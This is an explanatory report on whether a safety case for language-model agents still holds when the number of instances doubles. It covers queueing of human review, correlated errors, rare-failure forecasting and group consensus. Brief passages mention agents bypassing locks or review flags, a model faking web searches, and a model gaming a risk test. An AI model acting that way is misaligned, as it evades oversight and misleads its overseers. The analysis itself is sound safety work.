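They then proved that no algorithm can decide synchronizability for all systems with three or more machines and a separate channel for each pair. The simple test works if the machines form a ring and send messages in one direction. Di Giusto, Laversa and Peters (2024), in *Synchronisability in Mailbox Communication*, found an algorithm for systems in which communication follows a tree. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether an algorithm could decide synchronizability for single-queue systems in general.

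A different property, k-synchronizability, is more useful in practice. A system is k-synchronizable if every run can be rearranged into rounds of at most k sends followed by at most k receives, without changing the order of actions that depend on each other. *On the k-synchronizability of systems* (Di Giusto, Laversa and Lozes, 2019) proved that an algorithm can decide whether a system has this property for a given k. If it does, an algorithm can also decide whether the system ever reaches a bad state with unlimited buffers, even if some runs would fill a buffer of any size. *Guessing the buffer bound for k-synchronizability* (Di Giusto, Laversa and Lozes, 2021) then showed that, with single queues, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable k exists. So a company with a k-synchronizable design could prove once that the system never reaches a bad state, and would not have to repeat the proof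 when it raised a buffer limit.

Even specialists have made mistakes in proofs of this kind. The 2019 paper corrected earlier proofs about k-synchronizability and an algorithm that wrongly accepted some systems and wrongly rejected others. Basu and Bultan's flawed test had also passed peer review more than once. A safety case that uses such a theorem to extend a check of a small system to a larger one should state exactly which version of the theorem it uses and show that the design meets every condition.

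### When more resources make things worse

It is tempting to skip all this on the grounds that extra capacity can't hurt. Two old results from computing show that it can.

Ronald Graham, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied how long a set of jobs takes when several processors share them. His best-known example has nine jobs, which take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 minutes. Job 9 can't start until Job 1 is finished, and Jobs 5 to 8 can't start until Job 4 is finished. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first job on the list that is ready.

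Three processors finish all the work in 12 minutes, but four take 15. The fourth processor starts Job 4 immediately, so Jobs 5 to 8 are ready after 2 minutes and soon occupy all four processors. Job 9, the longest, has to wait until minute 6. With three processors, Job 4 starts later, so Job 9 is the only job ready when Job 1 finishes at minute 3. Job 9 starts then and runs alongside the others.

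Graham also proved that going from m processors to a larger number n can lengthen the schedule by a factor of at most 1 + (m − 1)/n, if the individual jobs take no longer. For a move from 40 to 80 processors, this factor is just under 1.49. A batch of jobs that takes 40 minutes with 40 processors will therefore take less than an hour with 80, whatever order the jobs run in.

The other result is about memory. A computer with limited fast memory keeps some pages of data there and fetches others when a program needs them. Each fetch is called a fault. László Belady and his colleagues at IBM found that adding fast memory can increase the number of faults if the computer always discards the page that has been there longest. For example, if a program uses pages in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, there are 9 faults with room for three pages and 10 with room for four.

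The problem disappears if the computer instead discards the page the program used least recently. The larger memory then always contains everything the smaller one would, so it can never have more faults. With this rule, the same requests cause 10 faults when memory holds three pages and 8 when it holds four. An engineer who wants to argue that a higher limit can't hurt needs a proof like this for the specific rule the system uses.

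### Claim A at 80 instances

Claim A is unsupported at 80 instances. Nobody has shown it to be false, and an engineer could reasonably expect it to hold because the known cutoffs for simple locks are so small. But the safety case relies on a proof, and an expectation can't replace it. The company has four practical ways to restore support for the claim.

One option is to find a cutoff. If the lock fits the pattern that Jacobs and Sakr describe, the cutoff is 3 and no new model check is necessary. This requires showing that the real design, including the lock library, fits the pattern. A design with a 64-entry table that discards old locks does not fit it.

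A proof by induction could establish the claim for every number of instances, and for a simple lock the argument is short. Suppose the lock service keeps one owner field for each account, containing either "free" or the name of one instance. The invariant is that if an instance is editing an account, that account's owner field contains that instance's name.

- At the start nobody is editing, so the invariant holds.
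- The service grants a lock only if the field contains "free". By the invariant, nobody is editing that account, so writing a new name in the field does no harm.
- An instance stops editing before the service changes the field back to "free".
- No other step starts an edit or changes the field.

Every step preserves the invariant, so it always holds. The field can contain only one name, so two instances can never edit the same account at once. The number of instances doesn't appear in the argument.

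The lock table would come up at the last line of the list. If the library frees an old lock to make room, it changes the field while an instance is still editing, and the proof fails. A lock that expires after a time limit has the same problem if a slow instance keeps editing. The check at 40 missed the table because the model left it out, whereas anyone writing the proof has to ask what else can change the field. This is a good reason to attempt the proof even if a larger model check would be easier.

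The company could also repeat the model check with 80 instances. With three activities and interchangeable instances, there are 3,321 combinations instead of 861, which a computer can check easily. In a more detailed model with ten activities, the number rises from about 2 billion to more than 600 billion. The model should include the lock table this time, so that the checker can find the error if the library discards old locks.

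One check at 80 instances would also cover smaller numbers, because an idle instance doesn't affect the others and a system of 80 with some idle behaves like a smaller one. In other designs, such as one where instances wait for a majority vote, an idle instance can change the result, so the company would have to check each size it meant to use. In either case, a later move to 120 would need another check.

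Finally, the company could divide the agents into two groups of 40, each handling its own accounts. The existing proof would cover each group separately, but the company would also have to prove that the groups don't interact. Every account would have to belong to exactly one group, even while staff are moving accounts from a busy group to a quiet one. The proof would also have to address transfers between customers, which might involve an account from each group. The groups would need separate lock tables, because together they could fill the table of 64 entries even though neither could do so alone. And if one group's server failed and the other took over its agents, there would be 80 in one group again.

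For Claim A, the inductive proof seems the best choice because the lock is simple, the argument is short, and the result would still hold after the next raise. The company should still fix the lock table, because the proof holds only if the library never frees a lock that is in use. Separate groups make more sense for agents that coordinate in complicated ways, where nobody can find an invariant and a larger check would take too long.

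### When the components are language models

All of these methods treat an instance as a machine with a known set of states and rules, which a language model is not. The usual solution is to put the rules in the surrounding software and assume as little as possible about the model. For example, the proof above would still work if an agent could ask for any lock at any time and for any reason, provided that the agent can edit an account only through software that first checks the owner field.

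That condition can fail if an agent also has a database tool, or permission to run its own scripts, and uses either one to change an account without asking for a lock. The proof covers only the ways of changing an account that the model includes. Giving the agents a new tool can therefore undermine Claim A even if the number of instances stays at 40.

Claim A can also hold while the harm it was meant to prevent occurs. An agent might read the balance before it asks for the lock, wait while another agent adds a refund, and then save a total based on the old balance. The refund is lost even though the two agents never edited the account at the same time. In ordinary software, a programmer can make the code read the balance after taking the lock. A language model may still have the old balance in its context, the text it is working from, and use it even if its instructions say to check again.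 The company would need software that refuses to save a change based on an old version of the account.

Claims that something will eventually happen are harder to protect than claims that something never will. A proof that allows for any agent behavior has to allow for an agent that takes a lock and never releases it, so it can't establish that every refund is eventually paid. Some of the agents that Xia and colleagues tested got stuck even though they never broke a lock. A time limit on locks would free the account, but the software would then have to reject anything the slow agent tried to save after its lock expired.

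Cutoffs are even less useful for the messages agents write to each other. Known cutoffs usually depend on interchangeable instances or tightly limited messages, but language-model agents can read each other's names and send any text. Letting the token carry a single bit was enough to make verification of the token ring undecidable. The theorems can still apply to the underlying locks, but not to the agents' messages.

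The theorems also assume that each instance runs the same program however many others there are, but this may not hold when the company adds agents. If its agents share a message board, 80 agents will fill it about twice as fast as 40, so each agent will have more text from the others in its context and might decide the same refund differently. Raising the number of instances would then, in effect, have changed the program that each instance runs. Nobody can calculate the size of this effect from the design, so the company would have to measure it.

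## How measured risk changes as more instances run

Under Claim C, unflagged serious errors occur at most once in 100 million actions. This rate is per action, so the claim still holds if the company doubles its instances and each action is as safe as before. But the instances will take twice as many actions, so the company should expect twice as many errors. It also has to check that each action is as safe as before, because growth brings different customers and because agents can influence each other.

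### Twice the actions

Claim C's error rate is an upper bound of 3 in 300 million, calculated by applying the rule of three to 300 million tests with no errors. Forty instances take 14.6 million actions a year. Multiplying those actions by the rate gives the most errors the company should expect in a year, and 1 − e^(−expected errors) gives the chance of at least one.

| | 40 instances | 80 instances |
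|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 14.6 million | 29.2 million |
| Expected serious errors a year, at most | 0.146 | 0.292 |
| Chance of at least one in a year, at most | 13.6% | 25.3% |
| Clean tests needed to keep the annual figure at 0.146 | 300 million | 600 million |

The chance of at least one error doesn't quite double, because some years would have more than one. At high volumes the two measures come apart completely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It will produce one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. (Their formula treats the two as equal, which works only when the expected number is well below one.)

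Whether the safety case still holds after the raise depends on the units of its risk claim. Claim C is a rate per action, so it still holds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets its threshold per year, and if the company had promised at most 0.146 errors a year, its evidence would no longer support that promise at 80 instances. This is because the expected number of errors depends on the number of actions per year, not the number of instances. The evidence would still support the promise if the 80 instances each took 500 actions a day, but not if a software update made 40 instances twice as fast.

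To keep the annual figure at 0.146, the company would have to show that the error rate is below one in 200 million, which takes 600 million tests with no errors. The existing 300 million count towards this if the system hasn't changed, but the next 300 million may produce an error. If the true rate were exactly one in 200 million, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 600 million tests. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about one in 5.7 billion. A single error raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.74, and the company would then need about 950 million tests in total, with no second error. If it fixes the fault instead, the earlier tests were run on a different version of the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

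### When instances fail together

The expected number of errors doubles whether or not the errors are independent, because expected values can always be added. The 25.3% chance of at least one error, however, assumes that the errors are independent.

Suppose instead that serious errors happen only on rare bad days, when something shared by all the instances, such as a strange date format in a bank's data, causes each to make one error. At the limit of Claim C, 40 instances would still make 0.146 errors a year on average, but these would arrive as 40 errors on one day every 274 years. With 80 instances, bad days would be just as rare, but each would bring 80 errors instead of 40.

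Most systems are probably somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how far the errors of N agents cancel out when averaged:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's errors and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. A company cares more about the total error than the average, so it should multiply the formula by N² to get the variance of the total. With no correlation, going from 40 to 80 agents increases the standard deviation of the total by 41%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the increase is 91%, close to the 100% it would be if the agents' errors were perfectly correlated.

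Ross and colleagues then measured the correlation by giving seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios and removing the part of each model's trades that responded sensibly to the gap between price and value. What remained was so correlated that combining any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single one. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so a company that splits its work between two suppliers may gain less protection than it expects. The study tested different models, whereas the invented company runs copies of one.

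Agreement between agents can also be helpful. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders that acted at random. But when every model received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline. This shows how similarity between models can become harmful when they all receive the same bad input. The experiment varied the models' share of traders but not the total number, so it provides little evidence about raising that total from 40 to 80.

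The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same danger across whole industries, where a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the risk is highest when all the agents in a system use the same base model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick analogy with crop failure isn't enough to make the case against relying on one model, and they doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. Sharing a model also lets a company fix a fault everywhere at once, although all 80 instances may already have paid out wrong refunds by the time the company finds it.

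One simple protection is a cap on the total value of refunds per hour across all instances. It limits how much can be lost to refunds in a day, whatever the cause, as long as the cap doesn't automatically double when the number of instances does.

Shared failures also weaken the test result. Suppose the 300 million test actions came from 3,000 customer scenarios, each run 100,000 times with small variations. If errors depend mainly on the scenario, the company has in effect run only 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, it can then conclude only that at most one scenario in 1,000 causes serious errors, a much weaker bound than one action in 100 million.

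### Forecasting beyond the tested volume

The invented company has tested about ten times as many actions as 80 instances would take in a year. Real developers, by contrast, usually run hundreds or thousands of test queries on a model that will receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate risks at volumes far beyond the tested one, even if no failure has yet occurred.

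Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that looks safe when asked once may produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close a query came to causing a failure, which a pass-or-fail result does not. Angell and colleagues asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but the model answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

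The forecast then has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, by repeated sampling or directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are (the highest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 score) and fit a straight line.
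4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. On their scale, this means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same fraction. In this invented example the exponent shrinks by a third each time:

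| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10^(−6), or one in a million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10^(−4), or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures. According to the forecast, though, a deployment with 100,000 queries is likely to include a query that fails about once in 60 attempts.

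Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In one set of forecasts, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all their experiments, the largest deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test set.

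They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for each application. Their forecasts of the highest probability across these prompts were off by an average of five percentage points.

Most of the chemistry results concern the probability of one exact sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. A smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information, also gave accurate forecasts. But a line fitted to ten data points is uncertain, and a tenfold margin of error is wide for a company that wants to double its instances. The company can use the method to predict that failures will probably appear somewhere in the next hundredfold increase, but not to distinguish the risk at 40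 instances from the risk at 80.

The method also assumes that each kind of query is as common in the test set as in live use. Even then, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models tested.

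They explain this with a password game, in which a model must keep a secret from users who try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts carried no information about these attacks, so fitting it differently would not have helped.

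Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. During training they repeatedly split the prompts at random into a small test set and a large pretend deployment, used the test set to forecast risk in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They blocked adjustments that would have improved the forecast by making a prompt riskier. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a maze game in which only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps. It also lowered the highest risks.

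A model might learn to pass such a test without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, in a part the risk score didn't cover. The researchers checked 8,064 longer answers and found that the original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained one in none. But they trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the new prompts they tested were all of the kinds used in training. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to retrain it.

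Another approach is to make rare failures more common on purpose. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it becomes less reliable for the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that for these failures, existing methods can be biased or return an estimate of exactly zero, which readers could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

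### Growth changes who the customers are

A company's first customers are rarely typical of its later ones. It may begin with a few clients who have simple accounts and staff who know the product, then add larger clients and expand into other countries and languages. Fraudsters also have more reason to study a system as it handles more money. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may use a model in new settings and that attackers may adapt their queries to it, but they tested neither.

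Which customers the new instances serve can matter much more than how many instances there are. Suppose actions for existing customers go wrong once in 100 million, the limit in Claim C, and the 40 new instances serve customers for whom actions go wrong ten times as often. The expected number of serious errors then rises 11-fold, from 0.146 to 1.6 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year rises to 80%. The 300 million tests would not reveal this if they contained only the existing customers' work. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rephrasing of requests, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

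The obvious remedy is to test on real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a new model. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 types of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release.

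Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed in real use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many of them barely changed. The worst error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

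Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real thing. Changes in the conversations mattered less, but the conversations came from successive versions of one product with a huge and fairly settled audience. When they used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A company entering a new market would probably see a bigger shift, and it would have no past conversations from that market to replay. It could first run a small trial with the new customers and replay the conversations from that.

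Replaying conversations also can't reliably reveal failures so rare that the sample probably contains none. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. The invented company has the same problem with Claim C. Replaying a month of the new customers' actions might uncover a tenfold increase in common mistakes, but it can't show that serious errors are as rare as one in 100 million. To show that, the company would need roughly another 300 million tests on the new customers' kind of work.

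### Whether larger groups of agents can agree

The discussion so far has covered instances that share a model but work separately. If they also read each other's messages, adding more of them can change what each one does. Researchers have studied this in groups of language-model agents that have to reach agreement.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions, and asked it to choose again. With most models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed a simple curve:

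P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group holds an opinion, an agent with a β of 1 picks it about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. An agent with a β of 3.5 picks it 80% of the time, and the group soon agrees. The β needed for quick, complete agreement is about half the natural logarithm of the group size, or 1.8 for 40 agents and 2.2 for 80.

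For most of the models, β also fell as the list of opinions got longer. The two trends cross at a critical group size, beyond which agreement takes impractically long. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. A team of GPT-4o agents that settled questions this way could have worked well at 40 agents and stalled at 80, even if none of the individual agents changed.

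These models are now old, and newer ones may have no such threshold. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models and found no threshold for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. GPT-4o still had one, but it disappeared when a sentence was added to the prompt saying how many agents held each opinion. Itkin concludes that the threshold comes from misreading long lists. That may be too simple, because GPT-4o did not do worse on longer lists when asked only which opinion was more common. The problem seems to arise when the model has to read the list and choose a side in one step. Because the threshold varied with the model and with a single sentence in the prompt, a record of a safe group size should include the exact model and prompt.

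Agents may also fail to agree in much smaller groups. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could settle, within 50 rounds, on a number that one of them had started with. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts. The choice of model mattered far more than group size. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Removing a warning that some agents might be malicious raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%. Both models are weak compared with those that companies now use, so the percentages themselves are little cause for concern.

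The number of agents isn't always important. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), only 165 of 2,160 games with 36 agents ended in agreement, but the trends were similar with other numbers of agents. The results depended more on how the agents were connected and whether they could message the whole network or only their neighbours. When agents could message the whole network, two models matched or outperformed human players in one arrangement.

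### When larger groups agree on the wrong thing

Agreement can be a problem too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words, such as "short" and "tall", gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, so it has 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to about 10,000 agents.

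The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words. Groups sometimes exaggerated a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where a single agent had none. With one pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more moved towards the other. Testing Llama agents alone or in groups of five would therefore have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

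Larger groups were also more predictable. In small groups, luck in the first few rounds could decide which word won, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a similar pattern for populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. For a safety case, this means that a few tests at full size may be enough to find out what a large group will do, but also that if the group settles on something harmful, it will do so every time.

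Those games had no right answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 2026) used 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added a term for the model's own preference to the earlier formula and looked for cases where a group of 50 agents could get stuck on the opinion it would normally reject. With Gemma 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60% of the pairs. On one contested political question, groups that began evenly divided always moved to the same side, but when 90% of the agents began on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. A minority of agents that never changed their answer could also move some groups to that side, and those groups didn't return when the agents left.

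The researchers call this misalignment, but they mean only that a group went against its usual preference. Some of the pairs of options were harmless, such as cats and dogs. They also tested three of the models in groups of 20 to 500. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew with group size, while the model's own preference tended to weaken. This is the reverse of the 2024 result, in which larger groups followed the majority less. Newer models seem better able to reach agreement in large groups, including agreement on a mistake.

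In nearly all these experiments, the agents' only task was to agree. They couldn't look anything up, and the options were usually arbitrary or matters of opinion. The invented company's agents edit accounts, which normally have a correct balance to check against. If each agent works alone and interacts with the others only through the locks, the group-size results hardly apply.

Tests with one agent at a time would miss errors that spread through the shared message board, even at 40 instances. If several agents wrongly post that a certain kind of refund request is fraudulent, an agent that reads this may refuse the next such request and post the same conclusion. With 80 agents, there will be more posts and more readers. The company should rerun some of its tests with 80 agents and a board that already contains a popular wrong answer, because the starting majority strongly affected the results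 of the opinion experiments. If the agents make more mistakes than they do with an empty board, the simplest fix is to let them share facts about accounts but not their conclusions.

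## What happens when review queues outgrow the reviewers

Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of actions that go to human review. This makes it harder to uphold Claim B, which states that a reviewer deals with a flagged action within about 30 minutes. The company can use queueing theory to work out most of the effect from how often flagged actions arrive, how many reviewers there are and how long a review takes.

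### How waiting grows with utilisation

Let λ be the number of items that arrive per hour, c the number of reviewers, and μ the number of items one reviewer can handle per hour. Utilisation is then

ρ = λ / (cμ)

For the company, λ is 120 and both c and μ are 12, which gives the 83% found earlier.

If ρ is below 100%, the queue grows and shrinks around a stable average. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the average number of items waiting (L) with the average time each one waits (W):

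L = λW

By Little's law, if 120 items arrive per hour and each waits one minute on average, two items are waiting on average. The law holds whatever pattern the arrivals follow.

To calculate the wait, the company needs a model of how arrivals and review times vary randomly. The usual model for several reviewers sharing one queue comes from Agner Krarup Erlang. It assumes that items arrive independently of each other and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long.

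Over a long period, the number of items in the system must rise from any number k to k + 1 as often as it falls back. Arrivals push it up at the rate λ, and reviews bring it down at the rate μ times the number of busy reviewers. Balancing these two flows for every k gives the share of time the system spends at each size. Adding up the sizes at which every reviewer is busy gives the chance that a new item has to wait:

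P(wait) = T / (S + T)

Here a = λ/μ is the average number of busy reviewers, S is the sum of a^k/k! for k from 0 to c − 1, and T is (a^c/c!) / (1 − ρ). The average wait is

W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

With 40 instances, a is 10, S is about 15,348 and T is about 12,526, so 45% of items have to wait. The reviewers have spare capacity for 24 items an hour, so the average wait across all items is 0.449 / 24 = 0.0187 hours, or 1.1 minutes.

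Waits grow quickly because the spare capacity is in the denominator. With 12 reviewers and no cap on the queue, the figures are:

| Instances | Items an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting | Share waiting over 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 83% | 1.1 minutes | 2.2 | 0.002% |
| 44 | 132 | 92% | 3.5 minutes | 7.6 | 0.5% |
| 46 | 138 | 96% | 8.4 minutes | 19 | 7% |
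| 47 | 141 | 98% | 18 minutes | 43 | 26% |
| 48 | 144 | 100% | never settles | never settles | never settles |

Going from 40 to 46 instances adds 15% to the work and makes the average wait more than seven times as long. At 48 instances, the reviewers can in theory just keep up, but they have no spare capacity to make up the time they lose whenever the queue is empty, so the average wait keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

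### What the queue depth of 60 was doing

At 80 instances, 240 items arrive per hour and the reviewers handle 144, so an uncapped backlog grows by 96 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 768 items would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another 5 hours and 20 minutes.

The cap of 60 prevents this. The wait at a full queue is 25 minutes with either 40 or 80 instances, because it depends only on the reviewers' average speed. But with 80 instances, the agents have to pause about 40% of the time, so they do the work of 48.

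With a queue depth of 600, the wait at a full queue is 250 minutes, ten times as long as with the smaller queue. The larger queue takes 6 hours and 15 minutes to fill, and no agent pauses during that time. Once it's full, the agents pause for 40% of the time again, because the reviewers are no faster than before.

A queue of 600 could make sense if the agents worked six hours a day and the reviewers stayed on for another four to clear the backlog. But the safety case would have to include a limit of about four and a quarter hours on the wait for review, and someone would have to show that a doubtful account change can safely wait that long.

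If the limit were raised only to 46 instances and the cap stayed at 60, the agents would pause about 0.3% of the time, or four minutes a day. Claim B would still hold, but Claim A would need new support for the extra six instances.

### What the model leaves out

Flags can arrive together, just as errors can, so the average load on a normal day doesn't show how long a backlog could last. If a strange date format makes all 40 agents flag an action in the same minute, the reviewers have to clear 40 items on top of the usual flow. They have spare capacity for 24 an hour, so this takes an hour and 40 minutes. With 46 agents, they have spare capacity for only 6 an hour, so a burst of 46 flags would take more than seven and a half hours.

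Erlang's model also assumes that any reviewer can take any item. Suppose the company splits its 12 reviewers into four teams of three, each with a quarter of the items. Utilisation is still 83%, but the average wait rises from 1.1 minutes to 7, because one team can be idle while another has a backlog. On the other hand, review times may vary less than the exponential distribution implies. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait would be about half as long.

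The most important assumption for safety is that reviewers work at the same speed however long the queue is. People who can see 600 items waiting are likely to hurry. If they cut each review from five minutes to three, 12 reviewers could handle 240 items an hour, which matches the flow from 80 instances. The company would then measure a large increase in capacity, while reviewers might be approving changes they hadn't read properly. The five-minute review time is therefore a safety condition too, and the company should periodically plant mistakes and check how many the reviewers catch.

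### When the queue is full

Any queue with a cap needs a rule for items that arrive when it is full. The invented company pauses its agents, which keeps Claim B true. But pausing is safe only if the agents can stop at that point without causing harm. An agent that stops halfway through an edit may leave the account locked, so the customer can't use it.

The company could instead reject the action and tell the customer to try again later. Reviewers would still deal with every accepted item within half an hour, but the system would turn away 96 of the 240 requests each hour. Many of those customers would try again, adding to the number of requests. An agent might also try to reach the same result without raising a flag, so the system needs to block that result as well as the particular request.

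Letting flagged actions proceed unreviewed is the most dangerous choice, but it produces the best-looking statistics because the agents never stop and the queue stays short. Each hour, 96 flagged actions go through without anyone seeing them. Claim B is false for these actions, and Claim C doesn't cover them because it counts only unflagged errors. The safety case therefore contains no guarantee about the actions that the system marked as doubtful. A programmer can cause this by accident, for example by giving each review request a time limit and treating no answer as approval.

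Reviewing a sample is more controlled. If the company checked a random half of the flagged actions at 80 instances, reviewers would receive 120 items an hour and the average wait would again be 1.1 minutes. The sample would give a good estimate of how often flagged actions are wrong, but half the wrong ones would still go through. This may be acceptable for small refunds that staff can reverse the next day. The company could also review every large refund and only a tenth of the small ones, if it had evidence that the serious mistakes occurred in large refunds.

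The safety case should include the rule next to the queue depth, because the half hour in Claim B depends on whether the rule is "pause" or "proceed". Changing one to the other may take only a one-word edit.

### The Waymo backlog of 20 December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote staff, who reply with advice that the car may accept or reject. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The main account of what followed is Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars.

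Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later.

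The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and Waymo reported no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more confirmation requests than normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started to park the cars or bring them back to depots.

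City records show problems earlier in the afternoon. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes a resident's report of another stationary car at a dark intersection at about 2:30. Two stuck cars among hundreds don't contradict Waymo's account, but they were an early warning.

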